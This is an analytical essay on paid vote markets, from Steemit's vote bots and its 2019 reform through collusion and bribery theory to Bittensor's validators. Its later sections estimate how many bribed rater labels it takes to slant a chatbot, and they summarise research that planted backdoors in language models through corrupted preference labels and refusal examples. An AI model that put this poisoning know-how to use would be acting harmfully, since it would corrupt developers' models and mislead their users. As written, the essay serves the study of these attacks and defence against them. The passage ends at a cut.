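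According to Mishra's *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion*, authors who bought votes earned only $29 a week more in rewards than those who didn't. The most productive authors gained the most, and the least productive may have lost money after paying for the votes. Vote buyers stayed on the platform longer but gradually wrote less.

Mishra also found that the overall quality of contributions fell as more authors bought votes, and that the platform lost market value. The finding on market value is less convincing than the one on quality, because the price of STEEM also followed the wider cryptocurrency market. Li and Palanisamy observed that all three of Steemit's growth spurts coincided with surges in the price of Bitcoin.

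Steemit's reward pool refunded most or all of what buyers paid for votes, so the platform was in effect subsidising the trade. A buyer of preference labels would get no such refund from the AI developer. A laptop maker that paid raters to favour its brand, for example, would have to recover the money from extra sales.

A few Steemit users bought votes for attention rather than profit. One, commenting on paulag's analysis, said that few people read political posts and that bots helped them keep writing. The user also complained that some vote sellers refused political posts, so at least a few sellers seem to have cared what they promoted.

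### How large a voting ring has to be

Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2019), in *A Puff of Steem*, studied how self-promotion affects rankings under rules like Steemit's. In their model, every voter likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1, and a post's worth is the sum of those numbers. Honest voters look at the posts near the top of the list and vote for the ones they like, with a strength equal to their liking.

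The model can fail even if everyone is honest. Kiayias and colleagues proved that when voters have unequal stakes, some lists of posts will end up with the wrong post on top. Suppose Ann holds three tokens and Ben holds one. Ann likes post X completely and post Y by a third, while Ben likes only Y, completely. If their opinions counted equally, Y would score 1.33 and X would score 1. Weighted by tokens, X scores 3 and Y scores 2, so X ranks first. Stakes on the real site were extremely unequal. In the witness elections, one account's votes carried the weight of shares worth $19.8 million.

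When all voters have equal stakes, the model sorts any list of up to 70 posts correctly, but it can fail on longer ones because voting power is limited. The power spent on a full-strength vote takes about 2.4 hours to regain, so a voter can cast about 70 of them in the seven days that a post stays open. On a longer list, some votes have to be weaker than the voter's opinion warrants.

The researchers then simulated a ring of selfish voters. They started with 100 honest voters and 100 posts, and put one post that none of the honest voters liked at the bottom of the list. They added between 1 and 100 voters who supported only that post, and gave every voter an equal stake. Small rings did not move the post at all. When the ring reached about half the number of honest voters, the post rose to the top of the list.

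This threshold follows from the set-up. Honest voters gave the average post about 0.5 points each, so 100 of them gave it about 50, and chance rarely moved a post's total more than six points from that. Each ring member gave the unloved post one point, so a ring of 43 would beat hardly any of the honest posts and a ring of 57 would beat nearly all of them.

Fifty selfish voters among 150 can win with only a third of the total because honest voters divide their support among many posts. On the real site a much smaller share was probably enough, since honest voters could read only a fraction of the new posts and most posts received little support. The ring's share of the stake in use also mattered there, and a single bot could rent stake.

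Kiayias and colleagues also counted how many posts, starting from the top, were in the correct order. A single selfish voter could reduce that number to a handful. The measure is harsh because the count ends at the first swapped pair, even one that front-page readers would hardly notice. The size of the ring needed to lift a worthless post to first place is more relevant to vote buying.

### The reform of 27 August 2019

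Steemit's witnesses eventually agreed on a set of changes meant to make honest voting pay better than selling votes. The company behind the site explained the changes in *HF21*, named after the 21st "hardfork", or compulsory software upgrade. They all took effect on 27 August 2019.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split between author and voters | 75/25 | 50/50 |
| Payout for a given vote weight | Proportional | Lower for small posts, higher for large ones |
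| Downvotes | Used up voting power | A few free each day |
| Reward pool's share of new tokens | 75% | 65% |
| Penalty period for early votes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

The equal split halved the seller's advantage. An honest voter whose vote adds $10 to a post now earns $5. A seller can still collect up to $10, with $5 earned as a voter and at most $5 paid by the author, so selling pays up to twice as much as honest voting instead of four times. Steemit said it expected the package as a whole to make vote bots less profitable than choosing good posts, which the new split could not have done alone.

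The new reward curve reduced the value of small payouts. A user who read the formula from the code gave it in *RE: As a rule of thumb, the optimal voting time is before 5 minutes*. If r is a post's total vote weight and s is a constant, the post's claim on the pool is

claim = ((r + s)² − s²) / (r + 4s)

This equals r × (r + 2s) / (r + 4s). The fraction is close to one half when r is tiny and close to one when r is very large, so a unit of vote weight was worth up to twice as much on a popular post as on an unpopular one. In *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* (2019), Steemit predicted that posts earning more than 20 STEEM under the old rules would gain and those earning less would lose.

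The curve discouraged people from spreading self-votes over many minor posts. Two posts with a weight of s each have a combined claim of 1.2s, while one post with a weight of 2s has a claim of 1.33s, or 11% more. But the curve also gave authors a new reason to buy votes, as *The updated ecconomic insentives of STEEM (HF21)* pointed out before the reform. An author with little support could pay a bot to raise a post to the level where each vote was worth more, so this part of the package worked against the others.

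Free downvotes were meant to encourage other users to act as enforcers. A downvote reduces a post's payout. Before the reform, it also used up voting power that could have earned the voter a reward, so users who downvoted for the public good gave up potential rewards for a benefit that everyone shared. The new rules let users cast downvotes worth 25% of their voting power before further downvotes reduced their potential rewards.

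Downvotes hurt the buyer of a vote first and the seller later. Suppose an author pays a bot $4.50 for a $10 vote and expects $5 back. A downvote that cancels a tenth of the vote's value wipes out the author's profit, and a larger one causes a loss. The bot's owner has already been paid, but the bot's next vote will be harder to sell.

The two changes at the bottom of the table attracted less attention. The witnesses had asked for 10% of all new tokens to go to a fund for development projects, and took the money from the reward pool. In *RE: Hardfork 21*, a commenter calculated that authors' share of all new tokens fell from 56.25% (0.75 × 0.75) to 32.5% (0.65 × 0.50), a cut of 42%. Voters' share rose from 18.75% to 32.5%. The witnesses had wanted to cut the penalty period to one minute, but it ended up at five, according to *PSA: Change your Steemvoter vote delay to 5 minutes*.

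### What happened to the bots

Open vote selling collapsed within weeks. In *NewSteem Onslaught Continues as Vote Sellers Capitulate* (2019), the Steemit user buggedout charted the bid bots' income up to 15 October and found that it had fallen by more than 90% for nearly all of them. Campaigners had been downvoting posts that had received bought votes, sometimes automatically. A few sellers tried to placate the campaigners by donating to the development fund or choosing some posts by hand.

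Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, tested the effects using regression discontinuity in time. This method fits one trend to the data before a given date and another to the data after it, and treats any jump between the two as the effect of whatever changed on that date. Bots' upvotes and users' payments to bots both fell significantly.

Looking for a jump was sensible because bot use had already been declining. Paulag found that the number of posts sent to bots for promotion each day fell by 75% from its peak in May 2018 to October of that year. Simply comparing averages from before and after the reform in August 2019 would have made some of that decline look like an effect of the reform.

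Li, Xiao and colleagues reported that lending to bots did not change significantly. This is odd if the bots had lost most of their business, since they would have had less money to pay lenders. Buggedout noticed something similar in the wider market for leased voting weight, where the average yield fell only from about 18% to 16% in a month.

Some users suspected that the sales were continuing in secret. One commenter argued that the owners of former bots now claimed to choose posts on merit while taking payment elsewhere. Another reported that at least one large bot had begun offering a daily upvote to anyone who lent it voting weight. Because the vote was given in exchange for the loan, a search for payments followed by votes would miss this arrangement, and lending to bots would stay high.

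Lending may also have stayed steady for more innocent reasons. The reform doubled voters' share of each payout, which made borrowed voting weight more valuable to people who voted honestly. Former bots could earn more than before by voting without selling their votes, and could share the proceeds with their lenders. Tokens also took thirteen weeks to unlock, so large holders had a reason to keep lending while they waited. The steady lending is therefore only weak evidence of hidden sales.

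Likewise, sales fell by at most as much as recorded payments did, but the drop was probably still large. Bots had found customers by operating openly. After the reform, authors who wanted to buy votes had to find a seller they could trust and avoid the campaigners' attention.

### Separating the effects of simultaneous changes

Li, Xiao and colleagues estimated the combined effect of at least five rule changes made on 27 August. They attribute the results to one of these changes, the free downvotes, but their design can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed that day.

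Other evidence does support their explanation of the bots' decline. In the simplified example, selling votes was still twice as profitable as honest voting under the new split, and the new curve gave small authors more reason to buy. Neither change seems enough to have cut the bots' income by 90% in seven weeks. The downvoting campaign could have done so, because it meant that buyers would probably lose money. However, the example understates what a skilled honest voter could earn by finding popular posts early, so the split may have persuaded some holders to stop selling.

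Li, Xiao and colleagues explain the reform's side effects less convincingly. Human users voted less after the reform and wrote fewer posts and comments, which the researchers attribute to hesitation in the face of more negative feedback. But authors had also lost 42% of their share of new tokens, and the new curve cut small payouts further, so they had a good financial reason to write less even if nobody downvoted them.

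Two other studies of Steemit make the financial explanation more plausible. *From whales to minnows* (2024) examined a change meant to distribute rewards more fairly and found that users wrote more posts afterwards, though the increase was smaller among users with more capital or a better reputation. If a fairer distribution encourages posting, a curve that shifts money from low-earning posts to high-earning ones could discourage it.

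*Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform* (Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues, 2023) found that changes in financial rewards significantly altered the behaviour of both humans and bots. It also found that human activity tended to rise with bot activity, though less so on posts that already had many votes. The disappearance of the bots may therefore have been one reason people became less active. An author who had earned a few dollars with a bot's help might have lost interest once the bot was gone.

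The timing also complicates any estimate of the reform's effect. Steemit had described the changes in June, giving users two months to adjust before they took effect. If some users stopped buying votes or sold their tokens in July, the jump in August would understate the reform's full effect. Another compulsory upgrade soon afterwards makes the later data harder to interpret.

The blockchain holds enough detail for a better test. A researcher could follow authors who had never bought a vote and never received a downvote. If they also wrote less after August 2019, lower pay or the general mood would explain the decline better than downvotes of authors' own posts. Authors whose posts usually earned well over 20 STEEM would give a further comparison, since the new curve helped them while the new split hurt them. Neither comparison would be perfect, because people who see others attacked may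 become cautious.

### Downvotes as a weapon

Users could use free downvotes for enforcement, but also for private quarrels. Li, Xiao and colleagues found a significant increase in pairs of users downvoting each other, which they interpret partly as retaliation. Buggedout described good authors being harmed by other users' disputes, and opponents heavily downvoting a new project for promoting worthwhile posts while the campaigners did nothing to help.

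In *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) found that about 9% of downvotes from April 2016 to March 2020 were between users who had downvoted each other. Some of those were probably not retaliation, since two authors competing for the same readers might also downvote each other. The share was higher in the first few quarters, when there were few downvotes, and then settled near 9%. Part of the rise in mutual downvoting after the reform may therefore reflect a rise in downvoting overall.

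Sun and colleagues found that about 83% of downvoters cast no more than ten downvotes, and only 3.55% cast more than 100. Suspected bots, with names like "cheetah01", made up 14% of the accounts that cast more than 100. Some of these appeared to belong to one owner and followed a leader in downvoting the same posts, so enforcement involved automated coordination too. The researchers found no sign that users targeted particular topics with downvotes.

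An AI vendor that let raters challenge one another's labels would face a similar problem. Honest raters could expose bought labels, but a coalition could use the same challenges to discredit honest raters. A vendor at least has staff who can review disputes and remove accounts, whereas Steemit had no central authority that could delete a post from the blockchain.

### Newer platforms that pay for posts

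Yang et al. (2026) studied Farcaster, a social network where users can earn and tip with many different tokens. Most of the tokens led people to post more, but they often didn't improve the quality of the posts and sometimes lowered it. Users who repeatedly received rewards from an algorithm responded more strongly over time, which could encourage them to write for the algorithm instead of for readers. About 48% of the tips between users who did not follow each other went to someone in a different community.

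These findings suggest that the weakness Mishra found isn't limited to one site, though they concern payment for posts and tips and don't show a market in votes like Steemit's. People who are paid according to a measure of popularity have a reason to raise it, whether by buying votes or in other ways.

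## What a buyer of ratings needs and what it costs

Steemit's vote market worked because the site met every condition such a market needs. The buyer must care about the result and reach enough voters to change it. Voters must be able to prove how they voted, or they could take the money and vote as they liked. They must also trust the buyer to pay. The bribe must exceed the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

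Political elections usually fail several of these tests. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 analysis by Daian and colleagues, gives three reasons: vote buying is a crime in most places, a secret ballot lets the voter cheat the buyer, and nothing guarantees that the buyer will pay.

### Rules that stop individuals but not groups

"On Collusion", a 2019 essay by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin collected in *Proof of Stake*, explains why rules that work against selfish individuals can fail against coalitions. Suppose a blog is worth a little to each of 10,000 readers, and a website lets each reader send the writer $1 of the site's money by clicking a button. The effort of clicking has to be worth much less than $1 to a reader, or hardly anyone would click. But then, because bribed clicks look the same as honest ones, a writer with no readers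 can pay 10,000 people one cent each to click, and spend $100 to collect $10,000.

Buterin traces the problem to game theory. When people decide separately, a game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. But some games have no stable outcome once people can form groups. For example, if any two of three people can decide how to split $300, there is always another split that two of them prefer. From an equal split, A and B can agree to take $150 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer A $200 and keep $100, after which B can offer C $200 and keep $100.

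Small bribes can be enough to buy votes because a voter gives up little by selling a vote that rarely changes the result. According to Buterin, two groups of candidates for the 101 elected delegate positions on the blockchain Lisk openly paid token holders to vote for them. One group had 55 members and the other 33.

Buterin suggests two ways to counter collusion. One is to have a trusted panel review a few randomly chosen posts, with voters gaining or losing money depending on whether their votes matched the panel's verdict. This resembles checking raters with gold questions, and it only works where someone already has a verdict worth trusting. The other is to give people identities that they can't credibly sell.

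### A bribe that can cost nothing

Some voting systems pay people for agreeing with the majority, in the hope that everyone will tell the truth because they expect others to. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to corrupt such a system, using a method devised by the computer scientist Andrew Miller. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount.

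Suppose 101 people vote on whether a false statement is true, and P is $1. A briber promises $1.10 to everyone who votes "true", but only if "false" wins. Each voter now faces these payoffs:

| What most others vote | Payoff for voting "false" | Payoff for voting "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "False" | $1.00 | $1.10, from the briber |
| "True" | $0 | $1.00, from the system |

Voting "true" pays each voter more, whatever the others do. If everyone accepts the offer, "true" wins, the system pays all 101 voters their usual dollar, and the briber owes nothing. The briber loses the most if the attack narrowly fails, with 50 people accepting and 51 refusing, which costs $55. The briber therefore needs to convince voters that $55 is available, but may never have to spend it.

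Deposits increase the amount of money a briber must have available, though a successful attack would still cost nothing. Suppose voters on the losing side of a close vote forfeit $20. The bribe then has to exceed $21 to cover the deposit and the missed reward, so the briber needs about $1,055 available instead of $55.

Voters could also try to exploit the briber. If 60 of them voted "false", the correct answer, and 41 took the bribe to vote "true", "false" would win and the group would collect both kinds of payment. But each of the 60 could earn ten cents more by switching, and if ten did, "true" would win. Buterin concluded that arrangements like this would probably collapse.

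The argument assumes that most voters care only about the payment. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin had the same weakness in theory and had survived, perhaps because enough participants were altruistic to make an attacker doubt success. Arranging the payment, however, is practical. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* describes three bribery schemes that researchers built for Ethereum in 2025. The cheapest needed a bribe of 0.09 ether, about $334, if validators would accept any offer slightly above their normal reward.

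Vendors that give more work to raters who agree with their colleagues create a similar incentive. However, the briber has to know which answer won to tell whether a bribe is due, and an outsider couldn't easily find out because the vendor keeps its merged labels private.

### Receipts, and bribes that work without them

A receipt is evidence that lets a voter prove to a buyer how they voted. The cryptographers Benaloh and Tuinstra warned in 1994 that electronic voting systems could produce receipts by accident, because the mathematics that let voters check their own votes could also let them prove those votes to a buyer. They called a system without this flaw receipt-free. Later researchers aimed for coercion resistance, which also protects voters from someone who gives them orders before the vote.

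Public blockchains let every voter prove how they voted, and they also let vote buyers and sellers trade without trusting each other. Daian and colleagues wrote a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and makes payments automatically, to buy votes in an Ethereum poll. Holders deposit their tokens, the contract votes "yes" with all of them, and it then returns the tokens with a bribe. Identity checks don't prevent this, since a verified person can still sell their vote.

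The researchers also outlined a secret version, which they called a Dark DAO. It would use chips that can prove which program they are running, so sellers could show they had installed software that votes as the buyer wants. Outsiders could not count the bought votes. Practical obstacles include flaws in the chips and the need for a licence from the manufacturer.

MACI, a voting scheme that grew out of Buterin's proposals, tries to prevent voters from proving to a buyer how they voted. Voters send encrypted votes to an operator, each signed with a secret key, and can privately replace their key at any time. The operator ignores votes signed with an old key. A voter can show a buyer a signed vote for the buyer's candidate, but can't prove that the key was still valid when they signed it. The operator can see the votes, so voters have to trust it not to reveal them.

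A buyer can still bribe the whole group. *MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a contract that pays every registered voter if the buyer's side wins, however they voted. Suppose 1,000 voters each value the honest outcome at $10, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result. With receipts, a bribe of just over one cent per voter is enough, or about $10 in total. Without receipts, the buyer has to promise each voter more than $10, or over $10,000 in total.

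Secrecy therefore raises the price about a thousandfold in this example, but it helps much less if most voters don't care. If 501 of them value the outcome at only ten cents, the buyer can win their votes by promising everyone slightly more than that, just over $100 in total, however strongly the other 499 feel. The post suggests adding decoy voters whose votes don't count, so that the buyer has to pay them too. This fails if the buyer can find out who the real voters are.

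### Putting a price on secrecy

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, in *B-Privacy* (2026), turned this reasoning into a measure of privacy. They define the privacy of a vote as the smallest total bribe that would give a buyer a chosen chance of winning, given what the organisers publish. In their model, a voter who prefers "no" will vote "yes" if

b ≥ Δ × U / α

Here b is the bribe, U is the amount of money a "no" result is worth to the voter, Δ is how much their own vote changes the chance of that result, and α is how much voting "yes" raises their chance of receiving the bribe.

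A voter who values "no" at $100 and has a 2% chance of deciding the result loses $2 on average by voting "yes". The bribe needed to offset this loss depends on α, the chance that the vote determines whether the bribe is paid. If votes are public, the buyer pays only for a "yes" vote, so α is 1 and a $2 bribe is enough. If the organisers publish only the winner, the vote affects payment only when it decides the result, so α is 2% and the bribe has to be $100. Publishing blurred totals gives a price in between, such as $8 if α is 25%.

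The researchers studied DAOs, organisations whose members vote with tokens. Exact totals can reveal secret votes when members hold different amounts. If Alice has 1.2 tokens and everyone else has one, she voted for the side whose total ends in .2. Using only totals and token holdings, the researchers could identify at least one person's vote on 81% of 3,844 proposals, and every vote on 29%.

Their remedy is to publish the correct winner but add random noise to the totals, usually less than 10% of all votes. Across 2,503 proposals in 27 DAOs, this method raised the cost of bribery by a geometric mean factor of 3.5 compared with publishing every individual vote. The figure comes from simulated preferences, not observed bribes, and the researchers assumed a buyer could predict each person's vote with about 84% accuracy.

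Adding noise helped little where a few large holders could decide the result, because noise can't hide a very large vote. Those holders are also the best targets for bribes. In one proposal with 556 voters, the cheapest strategy was to bribe only 16 of them, even with every vote public. The market for such votes is already large. Breckenridge and colleagues put vote buying on the trading platform Curve at more than $250 million.

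### Markets that pay for judging AI

Some blockchain projects pay participants to evaluate AI systems, and they share many of Steemit's weaknesses. The best-studied is Bittensor, a network of marketplaces called subnets. In each subnet, "miners" run AI models and "validators" score their output, usually with software. The network pays both in newly created tokens. It weights each validator's scores by the validator's stake, and pays validators more when their scores are close to the consensus. The incentives for buying these scores are similar to those for buying human preference labels.

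*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 64 subnets up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of it. One person can own several wallets, so a buyer might have to approach even fewer people. *BitTensor* (2020), the original design paper, argued that colluders would lose influence over time, but assumed that honest participants held most of the stake.

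Lui and Sun, who work for another company in decentralised AI, also found that validators' rewards followed their stake much more closely than their performance. They measured performance by agreement with other validators, though, which can't show whether the scores were accurate.

Bittensor's largest validators used to vote on how much money each subnet received. *Dynamic TAO* (Rao, Dr. Nick and 0xcacti) warned that a subnet's owner could offer validators a share of the subnet's revenue in return for voting to give it more money. The paper gave no examples of this happening. In February 2025 Bittensor replaced the votes with a market in which subnets with higher-priced tokens receive more money.

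People can now influence subnet rewards by trading tokens. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that the co-founder acknowledged in April 2026 that selling tokens had changed the rewards of three subnets, as any trade would. A buyer of influence has to risk money on the token's price but doesn't have to find anyone to bribe. Taostats' *Root Reborn* describes a later proposal to let validators choose among subnets again.

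Within subnets, paying validators to match the consensus rewarded copying. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that validators could calculate the consensus from published scores, submit it as their own and earn more per token than those who did the work. Bittensor's answer is to hide new scores for a time, which works only if the miners' ranking changes quickly enough to make old scores a poor guide. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a similar delay for people who audit AI reasoning, along with randomly chosen committees.

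Delaying the publication of scores stops evaluators from copying each other but doesn't stop bribery, since the buyer can check the scores once they are public. Fines for disagreeing don't help either. Under *PolyLink* (2025), a design for a decentralised AI service, evaluators whose scores are too far from the median lose part of their stake. A briber could promise to cover that loss for anyone who gave a chosen score. If most evaluators accepted, the median would move to that score, so nobody who accepted would be fined and the briber would owe nothing.

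Tests with known answers are more promising. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) suggests inserting them at random and making the penalty large enough to offset their rarity. If cheating gains $1 per task and one task in 50 is a test, the penalty for failing has to exceed $50. The network could take this from a validator's stake, but paid raters normally put down no deposit, so a vendor can threaten them with little beyond lost work and unpaid wages.

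### Bribing people who rate for a living

Paid rating meets the conditions for a vote market less well than Steemit did:

| What a buyer needs | Steemit | Paid rating |
|---|---|---|
| A vote that matters | Changed a post's ranking and payout within seven days | May change a later model, possibly the wrong company's |
| Enough voters | One bot with a large stake | Several raters who happen to receive the same pairs |
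| Proof of the vote | Public record | A picture of the screen, or control of the account |
| Credible payment | Public payments and known sellers | Private promises |
| A bribe above the expected penalty | Easy before the 2019 reform, harder once users downvoted bought posts | Has to cover the risk of losing the job |

Task assignment is probably the buyer's biggest obstacle. On Steemit the buyer chose the post, but a laptop maker that bribes a rater has to wait for the vendor to send that rater a question about laptops. If one prompt in 500 is about laptops and the rater judges 40 pairs a day, such a question arrives about once every 12 working days. Other raters may then outvote the bribed one. Influencing the result is easier when the pool of raters is small and specialized, or when the developer collects only one label per pair.

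Raters differ from the voters in Breckenridge and colleagues' model because they usually have no stake in the result. A rater may not care at all which laptop a chatbot recommends. What they have to lose is their job, so the condition for accepting a bribe becomes

α × b ≥ Δ × U + expected penalty

with U close to zero. Consider a rater who earns $15 an hour for 20 hours a week and would need ten weeks to find equally good work. Dismissal would cost them $3,000. If each slanted label carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of dismissal, the expected penalty is $3. A buyer who can verify the label therefore has to pay at least $3 for it, plus whatever it takes to overcome the rater's conscience.

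The same calculation makes a group bribe much less attractive than in a secret ballot. Suppose a laptop maker promises to pay every rater if the finished chatbot recommends its brand. One label might raise the chance of that by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the promised payment would have to be at least $3,000 per rater to offset a $3 risk. Raters would do better to label honestly and hope others took the risk. A large public offer would also alert the vendor. Denying buyers proof of individual labels or votes is therefore more valuable in paid rating than in an election where nobody can punish a bribed voter.

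Vendors can't completely stop raters from giving buyers evidence of how they labeled. A rater can show a buyer the screen, although images can be faked and even a genuine one doesn't prove that the label survived later checks. Letting raters privately revise recent labels would weaken this evidence further, much as replaceable keys do in the voting protocol MACI. Developers who publish individual labels or written reasons could also help a buyer confirm what a rater did.

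The comparison with Steemit holds best for middlemen. Someone who manages dozens of rating accounts could sell labels much as Steemit's bots sold borrowed voting weight. Buterin also warned of disguised bribes, such as a cryptocurrency exchange that offers free services and votes with its customers' tokens. The equivalent in rating could be a free assistant that suggests labels. Some raters already let chatbots choose for them, so whoever controlled a popular chatbot could slant those raters' labels without paying anyone.

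Someone who buys rater accounts doesn't have to persuade raters or verify what they submitted, because the buyer submits the labels and also collects the wages. The penalty for getting caught is also smaller. The buyer loses an account, and sellers have advertised accounts for as little as $25. At that price, a 1 in 1,000 risk of getting caught on each label has an expected cost of 2.5 cents per label instead of $3.

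Buterin's idea of an identity that nobody can credibly sell applies to rater accounts. An account is worth less to a buyer if its registered owner can lock the buyer out by contacting the vendor. Repeated identity checks also lower its value, because the buyer needs the owner's help to pass each one and may have to pay for it again.

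## How many bought labels it takes to change a model

The bribed rater in the earlier example wanted at least $3 for each slanted label. The total cost of influencing a model depends on how many labels the buyer needs. Arithmetic gives a first estimate of that number, and experiments with deliberately corrupted data show where it is wrong.

### When bought labels outvote honest ones

Suppose 75% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a buyer controls a share q of the labels and uses them all to vote for B. The share of labels favouring A falls to

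0.75 × (1 − q)

The Bradley–Terry formula converts that share into a gap between the two answers' scores. With honest labels, the gap is 1.10 in A's favour. If the buyer controls 20% of the labels, A gets 60% of them and the gap shrinks to 0.41. If the buyer controls one third, A gets half the labels and the gap is zero. Above one third, the reward model scores B higher.

A buyer may benefit well before the preference reverses. In RLHF, if the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength β, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.5, it multiplies those odds by 9 if all the labels are honest, but by only 2.25 if the buyer controls 20% of them. The chatbot still leans towards A, but it writes B much more often than it would have with honest labels.

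Bought labels do more harm than the same number of careless ones, because they all point the same way:

| What 20% of raters do | Labels for A | Score gap | Share of raters needed to erase the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 75% | 1.10 | – |
| Flip a coin | 70% | 0.85 | All of them |
| Reverse their honest judgement | 65% | 0.62 | One half |
| Always choose B | 60% | 0.41 | One third |

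The one-third threshold also depends on how much honest raters agree, and close comparisons are the cheapest to reverse. If a share p of honest raters prefers A, the buyer needs 1 − 1/(2p) of all labels to produce a tie. That is 47% when honest raters favour A by 95 to 5, but only 9% when they favour it by 55 to 45.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern one laptop. If a buyer pays for 34 of those 100 labels, the 66 honest ones give A an average of 49.5 votes, just under half, so on average the preference on that laptop reverses. Those 34 labels are 0.034% of the dataset. With so few labels, the result depends partly on chance, so buying 34 gives the buyer roughly even odds of reversing the preference, and a 98% chance takes about 43.

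At $3 each, 34 labels cost about $100. But if the vendor assigns tasks at random, a buyer needs deals with a third of the raters to expect to get a third of the laptop comparisons.

### What a majority of three changes

Suppose the vendor instead collects three labels per pair, from randomly assigned raters, and keeps the majority verdict. The buyer holds at least two of the three on a share of pairs equal to

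3q²(1 − q) + q³

This is 2.8% of pairs if the buyer controls 10% of the labels, and 10.4% at 20%.

Those figures understate the buyer's influence, because a single bought label is also enough for B to win whenever one of the two honest raters chooses B. A majority of three honest raters would pick A on 84% of pairs. With 10% of labels bought, A wins 75% of pairs, and with 20% it wins 65%. With one third bought, A wins exactly half, so the threshold is the same as without majority voting.

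Majority voting does help the developer, because it keeps A further ahead until the threshold and makes the buyer pay for more labels. The 100 laptop comparisons now have 300 labels, and the buyer needs just over 100 of them. A buyer who could decide where the bought labels went would need only 82, two on each of 41 pairs.

### Experiments with corrupted preference labels

These sums treat each pair of answers separately. A real model generalises from one prompt to another, so researchers have had to train models on corrupted data to find out what happens.

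Early work focused on whether such attacks were possible. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that corrupted preference data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a chosen trigger. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used corrupted human feedback to manipulate models trained by reinforcement learning.

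For *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added 2,000 slanted pairs to Anthropic's public preference data, making 4.6% of the pairs corrupt. They also used a dataset of 349,000 training pairs derived from upvotes and downvotes in an online community. Anyone who bought votes in that community, as writers did on Steemit, could have slanted the dataset without approaching any paid raters.

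More recently, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stages of training, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt included a particular phrase. They did this by reversing the labels on some randomly chosen pairs and adding the phrase to those prompts.

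DPO was easy to corrupt. On the smallest model, reversing 1.5% of the labels produced harmful answers to 92.8% of the test prompts containing the phrase, and reversing 2% produced them for all of those prompts. In RLHF, reversing 5% of the reward model's labels had almost no effect. A likely reason is that a reward model can only reward answers the chatbot writes. If the chatbot nearly always refuses harmful requests, a corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward.

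The researchers also corrupted an earlier stage of training, and the results fit that explanation. Before collecting preferences, developers usually train a model on example answers. Sanderson and colleagues' examples included 4,500 refusals, and corrupting 2% of these (90 examples) planted the backdoor with over 90% success. Honest preference training then suppressed it almost completely. But when they combined the 90 bad examples with 5% reversed labels in the reward model's data, the harmful behaviour came back in the larger models, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted it.

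In DPO, the effects of corruption at the two stages added up. Bad refusal examples alone had no effect after honest DPO, even at 4%. With 0.5% of the refusals corrupted (about 22 examples), reversing 1% of the preference labels was enough for the attack to succeed completely.

The researchers also simulated two attackers who used different trigger phrases and didn't know about each other. Neither attack cancelled the other, although the attacker who corrupted the preference data had the larger effect. In the DPO experiment on Llama, an uncorrupted reward model scored the answers 1.14 on average without a trigger and −5.23 with the second attacker's phrase, so someone testing the model without that phrase would have noticed little.

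A bribed rater would find this attack hard to copy, because most raters judge prompts that others wrote and can't add a phrase to them. A brand name is a more realistic trigger, since users mention brands anyway. But honest raters would also judge prompts about that brand, and the buyer would have to outvote them.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down from ordinary users

Chatbot users can also influence training, because many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and some developers train on the ratings. Users write their own prompts, so they control the subject more than most paid raters do, though the model still writes the answers.

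Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what a malicious user could do with only prompts and these two buttons. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of which promoted a falsehood or a bad habit. They used KTO, which trains models on approval or disapproval of single answers instead of comparisons. They then asked the model to choose between a sound answer and the promoted one, and also to answer freely.

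| What the feedback promoted | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | Rose from 34% to 80.7% | No effect |
| Insecure computer code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The results for free-form answers matter more, since that is how people use chatbots. In these answers, the model largely went back to what it had said before, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were corrupt. In a preliminary run with 5,000 corrupt examples out of 10,000, it repeated the planted falsehood in only 16% of its free-form answers.

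Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it and the feedback only had to change which version it produced. Buying a recommendation may be more like this than like planting a false fact, because a chatbot can already name the laptop maker's brand and the buyer only wants it to come up first.

The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score on a short test of knowledge across many subjects moved by a couple of points at most, so a developer who checked only such tests would have seen nothing wrong.

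When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, they reported effects of 11% on two-choice questions and 5% in free answers. They call these results comparable to KTO's, but both are far below 51%. The experiment still shows that the weakness isn't confined to one training method.

In the financial news experiment, the number of corrupt examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset. A hundred had a clear effect, and when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The laptop example suggests a reason, since the other 99,900 comparisons in that dataset are not about the laptop. Adding more like them would lower the share of corrupt comparisons without making the verdict on the laptop any safer.

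### Why a narrow change needs fewer labels

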